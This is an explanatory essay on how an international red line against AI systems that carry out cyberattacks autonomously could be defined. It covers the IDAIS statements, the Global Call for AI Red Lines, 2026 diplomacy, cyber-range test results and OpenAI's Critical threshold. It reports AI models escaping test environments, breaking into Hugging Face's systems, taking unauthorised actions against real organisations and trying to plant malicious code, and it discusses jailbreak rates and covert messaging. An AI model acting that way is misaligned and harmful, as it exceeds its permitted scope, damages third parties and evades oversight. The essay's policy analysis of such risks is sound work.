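# Defining a red line against AI systems able to conduct cyberattacks autonomously

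## Where the proposal comes from and what its wording leaves open

A red line on autonomous cyberattacks is a proposed international rule that would bar artificial intelligence (AI) systems from carrying out serious attacks on computer systems on their own. Chinese and Western scientists stated the idea in a single sentence in March 2024, and campaigners have since asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. "Red line" here means a limit that nobody may cross under any circumstances, whereas regulators of most dangerous technologies accept some risk and try to keep it small. Most of the words in the proposed rule have no settled meaning.

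The software on a hospital's patient records server may have a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read files without a password. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. Once the software's maker knows of the flaw, it can write a fix, called a patch, for the hospital to install. A flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. One exploit is rarely enough for a whole attack. The intruder has to study the network, get in, move from machine to machine, gain an administrator's powers and then copy or scramble the records. Security specialists call this sequence the kill chain.

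An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and able to take many steps towards a goal. In principle it can work through the whole kill chain, trying something, reading the result and trying again. Testers measure how far an agent gets by running it in a cyber range, a simulated network where a successful attack harms nobody. A developer's options after an alarming result depend on how it distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, check its customers' identities or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run or alter it, so nobody can recall it.

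### From prohibition to trigger

The proposal comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in 2023. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of an IDAIS meeting in Beijing, states that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It also sets four other red lines, against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, or mislead their designers and regulators about any of this.

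They would require developers to show by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems do not cross the line. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and a country would get access to global markets only if its domestic rules passed an international audit. Read literally, the proposal prohibits any system able to do such damage, however carefully its owner guards it.

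The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) turned red lines into a diplomatic demand. The French Center for AI Safety and the non-profit The Future Society manage the campaign, which began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent supporters and has since passed 300. The call itself contains no cyber rule, but in their questions and answers, which they have updated since the launch, the organisers give the example of a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". They also state that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. A Nobel laureate's signature on the call is therefore not evidence of support for this wording.

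The organisers list three cases that the ban should cover at a minimum:

- mass social engineering (deceiving people rather than machines) with AI help, within reach of novices and aimed at collecting login credentials at scale;
- autonomous attacks that run through the full kill chain against well-defended critical infrastructure;
- finding and exploiting zero-days at a pace that systematically outruns patching.

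The three descriptions fit awkwardly under one heading. A novice who sends out AI-written phishing messages is a human attacker with a helper, so the attack isn't autonomous, and its immediate result is stolen passwords rather than a power outage. The zero-day case depends on how quickly defenders patch, so the same model could be over the line one year and not the next. The rule also applies only to release, so a developer could build an agent that fits all three descriptions and keep it in-house without breaking the rule. The developer could also distribute it under some form of control, but the proposal leaves open how much control would be enough.

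IDAIS returned to the subject in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, carries the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and to fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The English text does not use the phrase "red line". The delay, which need not be permanent, is meant to leave time to assess the risk and repair vulnerabilities. This matters most for open-weight models because their release is irreversible. Trusted defenders would get the model early, and the most capable models would reach other users only with controls such as identity checks.

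Between 2024 and 2026, the consequence of crossing the line changed. The Beijing sentence rules out any model with serious attack capability, whereas the London thresholds rule it out only for the time being and set out a procedure to follow. The Beijing participants had already wanted thresholds of computing power or capability above which models must be registered, but for cyber, the threshold has now replaced the ban.

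The most likely reason for the change is that the ban had become outdated. In 2024 the participants wanted working tests in place before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines. By April 2026 the London statement's signatories judged that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They expected attackers with minimal means to gain some state-level capabilities within a year. By then, a ban on building such systems would have meant dismantling existing ones, and it would have taken a tool away from defenders, who have to find flaws before they can fix them. The drawback of the change is that a trigger has no built-in stopping point, so if every test ends in release after a few months' delay, the rule slows the spread of the capability without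 prohibiting anything.

Experts have also found it hard to write a red line for cyberattacks. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants named autonomous planning and execution of cyberattacks among the risks they found unacceptable. Yet neither of the two cyber red lines on record would forbid an agent from attacking a power company. One would ban deploying models capable of steganographic communication, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking output. The other would restrict outside models' access to sensitive datasets and infrastructure.

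The group agreed on the danger but did not produce a sentence forbidding it. It would be wrong to read too much into that omission. The Future Society notes that the listed lines had notable support but not full consensus. The ban on covert communication also appears in its lists for loss of control and for critical infrastructure, so it may have come from another discussion.

### The diplomacy in December 2026

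An agreement between governments can be binding or voluntary. A binding rule, such as a treaty in force or a national law, creates a legal duty, and breaching it can bring penalties or a court case. A voluntary norm is a public promise, and whoever breaks it mainly risks their reputation. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding", with companies left to "self-police".

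The Global Call's organisers ultimately want a binding treaty, but they set a smaller goal for December 2026. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would open treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. The organisers hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, would produce the list of red lines. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that on the opening day UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child-safety pledge and urged countries to align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, but it mentions no red line on cyberattacks. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

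Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, came closest to the hoped-for ministerial statement on 22 September 2026, when they called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This is the London approach, in which a trigger is followed by a procedure, and it does not open treaty negotiations. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

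Washington and Beijing held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such a channel is useful after an incident, but it does not prohibit anything.

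Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for human control of the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on minimum guardrails, but this claim warrants caution because BigGo Finance is a financial news aggregator. The most specific result is an understanding that humans stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. They would have to explain, among other things, whether a cyber operation counts as a major military decision.

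On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", a timeline that runs past the campaign's deadline. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risk. The only large summit left on The Future Society's 2026 calendar is the G20, which the United States will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

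### The undefined words

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI list three properties of a good red line. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and clearly breaches shared norms. Universality means that the line must hold across contexts, places and times. One of their examples is "No breaking into computer systems", where breaking in means gaining access without authorisation.

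That version does fairly well on clarity, because a tester can check whether the system entered without permission. It does less well on unacceptability, because it also covers trivial cases, such as an agent that bypasses a faulty login page to fetch a bus timetable. The Beijing participants excluded such cases by requiring serious harm, but this made their version less clear, because someone has to decide how much harm is serious. Both versions have a problem with universality. The London statement's signatories observe that the dangerous capabilities were until recently concentrated in states, and a line that applied everywhere would bind those states' own intelligence services and armed forces.

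*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends making a red line testable by fixing one case that is certainly acceptable and one that is certainly not, then working through examples to narrow the grey area between them. For cyberattacks, the two extremes are easy to identify. It is acceptable for an agent to break into a copy of a network on a cyber range, and unacceptable for an unsupervised agent to shut down a hospital for ransom. The cases in between are harder to classify, and each part of the Beijing sentence adds to the difficulty.

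The words "able to" make the rule depend on what a system could do, whether or not it ever does it. The same Beijing statement has a line on power seeking that says no system should "take actions" of a certain kind, so its drafters could have worded the cyberattack line in terms of actions too, but they chose capability. If a model could cripple a bank but reliably refuses to, whether it crosses the line depends on whether refusal counts as inability.

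"Autonomously" could describe an agent that chooses its own target, one that a person gives a target and then leaves unsupervised, or one whose operator repeatedly approves its actions without reading them. The red line on self-copying includes the words "explicit human approval and assistance", but the one on cyberattacks has no similar qualification. A proposal by American and Chinese experts is based on which decisions a human has to make.

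The term "cyberattacks" may or may not include espionage. A spy who copies a ministry's files leaves its systems running, and many governments would not want to call their own spying an attack. The requirement of resulting loss suggests that the drafters were concerned with effects, but espionage can also cause loss, since stolen designs can cost a company more than a week of downtime would.

The phrase "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" makes financial loss the standard for judging other harms, but doesn't explain how to compare it with deaths or a city losing its water supply. Some American states have written figures in lives and dollars into their AI laws. Even people who agree can end up with inconsistent figures. The London statement's closing appeal puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of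 millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. That passage has no legal force, but such a discrepancy would matter legally in a treaty.

The sentence also names no targets, whereas the Global Call's example is limited to critical infrastructure, which a voluntary UN norm already covers. It also sets no baseline for what people can already do without AI. The Beijing statement's line on weapons applies to systems that "substantially increase" what people can do, so a model that merely repeats a textbook does not cross it. But an agent that did only what criminals already do with free software would cross the cyber line if the losses were serious.

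The sentence also doesn't mention permission. Companies hire security researchers to break into their systems, and an agent good at that job has the ability the sentence rules out. The drafters could have written "unauthorised", as the Forum's text does, but the word would change little in a rule about ability, since a model has the same skills with or without permission.

Finally, the wording leaves open who must carry the duty. Its grammatical subject is "No AI system", but an AI system cannot sign a treaty or pay a fine, so the duty could fall on developers, users or states. The London signatories concentrate on "non-state actors", which the two official versions again define differently. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without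 a government's authorisation. A private firm that hacks on a ministry's orders would seem to fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

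## Banning what an AI system can do or what is done with it

A rule against AI cyberattacks can apply when a developer builds a capable system, when the developer releases it, when someone attacks with it, or when the attack does harm. A rule that applies earlier can prevent more damage, but it also stops more work that would never have hurt anyone. The table applies each version to an agent that could shut down a hospital's network.

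| Point | What breaks the rule | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Developing a system with the ability | The developer breaks it once training has produced the agent, even if nobody ever runs it against a real target |
| Release | Making the system available without set safeguards | The developer breaks it by publishing the weights or selling unrestricted access |
| Use | Launching an attack | The operator breaks it by sending the agent into the network, even if the agent fails |
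| Harm | Causing damage above a set amount | The operator breaks it only once the hospital has lost its systems |

A rule about building a system is a capability line, because it depends only on what the system can do. A rule about releasing a system is a release line. Rules about use and harm are both conduct lines, because they apply only once someone acts against a victim.

The Beijing sentence bans a capability. It mentions serious losses only to describe the attacks that a system must be unable to carry out, so a system can cross the line without causing any losses. The World Economic Forum council's "No breaking into computer systems" bans a use, and the London statement's thresholds apply at release.

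The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is harder to classify. Its organisers distinguish red lines on AI behaviours (what systems can do) from red lines on AI uses (what people may do with them). They list their cyber example under behaviours and label it "Cyber malicious use", but its text prohibits a release. In a treaty, the prohibition would matter more than the label, so the example is best read as a red line on release.

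None of these proposals defines the red line by the harm an attack causes. A rule that did could settle who pays and who goes to prison, but it would apply only after the harm had occurred, such as a hospital losing its systems.

### The case for a capability line

The argument for acting at the building stage goes roughly like this:

1. An AI-run attack could do serious damage before anyone is able to respond.
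2. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
3. Criminals and terrorists will not obey a rule against attacking.
4. So the rule has to apply before they can get hold of a capable system, which means when someone builds it.

The claim about speed is well supported for the attack itself. The London statement, in the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, describes operations that once took specialists weeks and that some frontier systems can now execute.

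For most of 2026, though, the expected wave of attacks did not arrive. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that there was still no matching rise in exploitation.

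Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and organisations that install patches and protect their passwords can still do a lot to resist them. The premise therefore holds for the many organisations that neglect those basics, but it is unproven for well-run networks.

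A developer cannot take back published weights, but how much this matters depends on how capable the published models are. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, but that the gap has since narrowed. It cautions that the narrower gap does not show whether open-weight models will also match the larger jumps that the frontier made after February 2026.

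All of this concerns publishing a model, and a developer can build one without publishing it. Justifying a ban on building requires the further claim that capable models are dangerous even inside the laboratory. That became much easier to argue in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, says the model discovered new vulnerabilities by itself along the way.

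Late that month, agents in AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs with open internet access, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into public open-source software. These were hacking tests, though, and stricter isolation would probably have prevented most of the unauthorised actions. The incidents are therefore a stronger argument for a duty to contain capable models during development than for a ban on building them.

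Many criminals will ignore a conduct rule, but people also ignore laws against burglary, and those laws are still worth having. The London signatories had not given up on deterrence, since they welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol to identify and deter attackers. The better argument for a capability line is that it places the duty on developers. A few companies train frontier models, and they are easy to find, whereas an attacker may be an anonymous person in another country. A capability line works only if it covers every developer that can build such a model, because one capable open-weight release from a country outside the agreement would supply the same criminals.

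The premises therefore make a good case for acting before the attack, and a weaker one for acting as early as the building stage.

### The case for a conduct line

Supporters of a red line on conduct can point to existing law. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force without naming any weapon, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever software the intruder uses. Some national AI laws also regulate particular uses. Courts and foreign ministries have long experience of arguing about acts, and they can judge an act without estimating what a model might be able to do.

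Some laws restrict hacking tools as well as their use. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) generally requires its parties to outlaw making or selling programs designed mainly for hacking, with the intent that someone use them to commit a crime. But general-purpose AI models aren't designed mainly for hacking, so this provision does little to restrict them.

A more serious difficulty is that such laws require a person who intended the intrusion. The basic British offence applies only if the intruder knows that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI was running a test and did not set out to attack Hugging Face, so a red line on conduct copied from the British offence might have applied to nobody. Legislators could fix this by banning a kind of carelessness, such as running an agent with serious hacking skills on a poorly isolated network. Someone would then have to define "serious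 hacking skills", so the red line on conduct would still depend on a capability test.

The other main argument for a conduct line is that defenders need the same skill as attackers, so a ban on the skill would also end its use in defence. The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. AISI spent two weeks testing a staging copy of its own research platform with frontier models and found several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The British government is also trying out frontier models to defend its own departments, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

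Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target, but a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on live machines. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix.

Even if Chismon is right, a ban would first take the skill away from law-abiding developers and their customers, while attackers kept the open models they already have. If a model is well ahead of anything criminals can get, withholding it from everyone would deprive defenders of their head start, which is a reason to give it to them early. A red line on conduct would allow this early access but would not provide it.

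### What a test can establish

If a rule refers to capability at any stage, someone has to measure that capability. A test shows only what the testers got a model to do with a particular set of tools, budget and safeguards. Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and if they do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

The most informative result so far dates from 1 December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that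 the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for models to find. They left none in Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could discover a way through by itself, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
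| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions of AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet connection. A set-up error also gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder with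 a foothold would be.

The result therefore doesn't show that the models can break in from outside, stay hidden from a competent security team or do lasting damage. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because it doesn't mark the limit of what the models can do.

Earlier models succeeded less often, even on an easier network. Until April 2026 no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did it in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. A newer version of Mythos managed 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded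 in all 12 attempts on a much harder network. That is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would do it only about 3% of the time if the runs were independent.

Failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or different prompting. A small number of runs can also miss a real ability. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts will fail ten independent runs in a row about 35% of the time, but an attacker who can make thirty attempts will probably succeed at least once.

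The tools a model is given can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their success in attacking a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking no longer held once the firm paired Sonnet 5 with extra attack software. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The firm sells cyber services and benefits from high estimates of the threat, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own ranking.

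The token budget has to be stated too. AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and a higher limit might well have given the same models a longer horizon.

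Another condition is the type of opponent the AI system faces. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders, because models are close to mastering networks that have none.

A legal text that says only "able to" leaves the test conditions to whoever runs the test. A usable version would have to specify the range or class of target, the tools, the spending limit, the number of runs and whether safeguards were on. It might cover any model that solves a specified range at least once in 20 runs, with its safeguards off, standard attack software and up to $1,000 of computing per run. These figures are illustrative, but if the text set specific figures, two laboratories could test the same model and reach the same answer.

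### OpenAI's Critical threshold

One company wrote a capability line for itself and then crossed it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability, and Critical is the highest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable frameworks. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states it, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

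- it can, with no human stepping in, find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and across many hardened critical systems that are in actual use;
- it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite OpenAI's rule for this level as an example of a red line already in operation. Under the rule, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI would itself decide when it had met this condition and could resume development.

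On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

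The formal rating came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence, most of which concerns zero-days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked for. In tests led by experts, Astra also chained several flaws so that opening a web page in a hardened browser let it run commands on the host machine.

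AISI's later result concerns the other condition, the end-to-end attack, and the institute says it supports the Critical rating. Findings from Irregular, an outside testing firm, fit that rating less well. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the individual tasks in network attack and vulnerability research, but in only 52% of those in evading detection. The model's successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular's targets may have been tougher than OpenAI's or AISI's. OpenAI's threshold depends on the word "hardened", and without an agreed meaning for it, testers can disagree about the rating even when they agree about what the model did.

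Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. The company paused some work, delayed the release and strengthened its safeguards. But on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, it restarted the large training run for future versions that it had held back. It declared Astra Critical four days later, and the declaration did not halt development.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that a Critical system needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before deployment. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. This procedure manages risk, but a limit that a company can rewrite when it reaches it is not a red line in the sense of one that nobody may cross.

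In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High, the level below Critical. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Thesis9 reports that on 17 November OpenAI published a system card rating both GPT-6.2 models Critical, extending the rating to a model from the cheaper Sol line. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals is available only to approved security users, and OpenAI monitors how they use it.

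### What "should be able to" can mean now

Systems with serious attack skills now exist, but under the Beijing sentence none should. Governments that wanted to adopt the sentence could read it in three ways.

Taken literally, a ban on the capability would require developers to withdraw the Astra models, delete the weights and train replacements without the skill. OpenAI could do that with models on its own servers, but nobody could do it with an open-weight model of the same strength once one appears. That could happen by the middle of 2027, given AISI's measurement that open-weight models lag by under ten months.

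Removing only the dangerous part of the skill would also be difficult, because much of the skill is a general ability to read and write code. The London statement recommends filtering high-risk biological knowledge out of training data, but makes no such recommendation for cyber knowledge. In addition, countries outside the agreement would keep their models.

On a more practical reading, "system" means the model together with its safeguards and its list of permitted users. The public version of Astra then complies if its safeguards reliably stop it from attacking, but so far they do so only in part. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, though classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection. Refusals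 make misuse slower and more expensive, but it would be misleading to say they make the system unable to attack.

A model can also behave well without being less capable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that imitated the original benchmark, while Astra, which is more capable at hacking, never did. This improvement would not affect whether a model crosses a red line defined only by capability.

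The remaining option is to raise the line to something no system has yet done, such as defeating an active security team across several well-defended power companies. That would keep the words "no AI system" without banning today's models, but models could reach the new line before a treaty was agreed. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, yet models solved it the first time the institute used it. If the time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than thirtyfold in two years, which is not long for a treaty negotiation. Diplomats would have to set the line well beyond what current systems can do and accept that many dangerous models would fall below it.

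### Release as a compromise

A rule that applies at release best fits the arguments on both sides. It takes effect before attackers get the model, and for open-weight models, release is the last chance to keep the model from them. The rule also leaves developers free to build models for defenders. Because releases are usually public, outsiders can check compliance more easily than with a ban on training. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company can delay a model, test it and open it to vetted users in stages.

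The rule would have to define "release" almost as carefully as "able to". Publishing weights clearly counts, and selling access through an interface probably does too. It's less clear whether a trial with twenty security firms counts, or use by thousands of the developer's own employees. The rule would have to distinguish kinds of access by what they allow. A developer can quickly end a supervised trial, so the safeguards for it can be lighter than those for a public launch. Weights that anyone can download should face the strictest test.

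A delay also needs a condition for ending it. The London signatories want to give defenders time to repair vulnerabilities, but defenders may not have finished by a fixed date. A hospital may install a patch months after the vendor issues it, and by then another developer may have released an equally capable model. It would make more sense to tie the end of the delay to measured repairs in the most important systems, and to set a maximum length so that one slow operator could not block a release indefinitely.

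A red line on release does not cover accidents that happen before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and during the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems in security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Thieves could also steal weights that a developer never meant to publish. A red line on release therefore also needs a requirement that developers isolate and monitor capable models from the start of testing. OpenAI adopted such measures for Astra in August, including isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitors that can interrupt a run.

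A ban on releasing AI systems that can conduct cyberattacks autonomously would not apply to an intelligence service that builds one and keeps it secret. A ban on building them would apply in principle, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to see inside such a programme. Governments can sometimes trace an attack after it happens, so a ban on using these systems for attacks is the one they have some chance of enforcing against other states.

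## What "without human assistance" means

A ban on autonomous cyberattacks has to specify how much human involvement takes an attack outside the ban. The Beijing statement's sentence on cyberattacks uses only the word "autonomously". Adding "approval and assistance" from the statement's line on self-copying would not settle the question, because a person can give either one alone, like a manager who only approves a break-in or a colleague who only passes on a password.

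A person can keep up to five roles in an attack by an AI agent:

- setting the goal, such as extorting money;
- choosing the target, such as a particular hospital;
- approving each action, such as logging in with a stolen password;
- watching what the agent does;
- being able to stop it.

An attacker who no longer approves individual actions still knows who the victim will be and can stop the agent. If the agent also chooses the target, the attacker may learn who the victim was only when the ransom arrives. If nobody can stop the agent, the attack continues even after the attacker realises it is hitting the wrong country.

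A person almost always sets the AI system's goal, even when they contribute little else. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the model the goal of solving a hacking test, and the model attacked a company that nobody had named as a target. A rule that classified an attack as autonomous only if the AI system had set its own goal would exclude that case and nearly every other one.

### What existing texts count as autonomous

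OpenAI's Critical threshold contains two tests of autonomy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes both in a comparison of company thresholds. The condition on zero-days requires the model to work "without human intervention", which rules out help while it is working. The condition on whole attacks requires it to work "given only a high-level desired goal", which limits the instructions it gets beforehand. An agent that carries out a detailed human plan by itself works without intervention, but it has received much more than a goal.

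Neither phrase mentions human monitoring. An operator who reads every command but never interferes has not intervened, so under OpenAI's wording the work still counts as the model's own.

California's SB 53 (2025), which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, treats watching differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the harm is above a certain level. On the natural reading, all three must be missing, so an attack falls outside the definition if even one person supervises it properly. The word "meaningful" presumably means that someone who watches a screen without paying attention doesn't count as a supervisor, but the act does not define it.

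The most detailed definitions come from weapons policy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, rank them and time the shot by itself. An operator-supervised system lets a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive still classes it as autonomous because the system can select the targets itself.

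The directive and SB 53 can give opposite answers about the same attack. If an agent picks hospitals to attack while its operator watches closely but never presses the stop button, the directive's definition makes the agent autonomous, because it selects the targets. It also acts without human intervention in OpenAI's sense. But it probably falls outside SB 53's definition, because a competent person is supervising it. If the operator instead names one hospital, starts the agent and goes home, the agent is semi-autonomous under the directive's definition, but SB 53's wording covers the attack.

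Applying the directive's test to computer networks would also require a definition of "target", which could mean a company, one of its servers or a single file. The directive partly addresses this with the term "specific target group", which means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. By analogy, the network of one named company would be a specific target group, but "every hospital that runs this software" would not. If an operator sent an agent against the named company, the agent could choose which of the company's servers to attack and still count as semi-autonomous.

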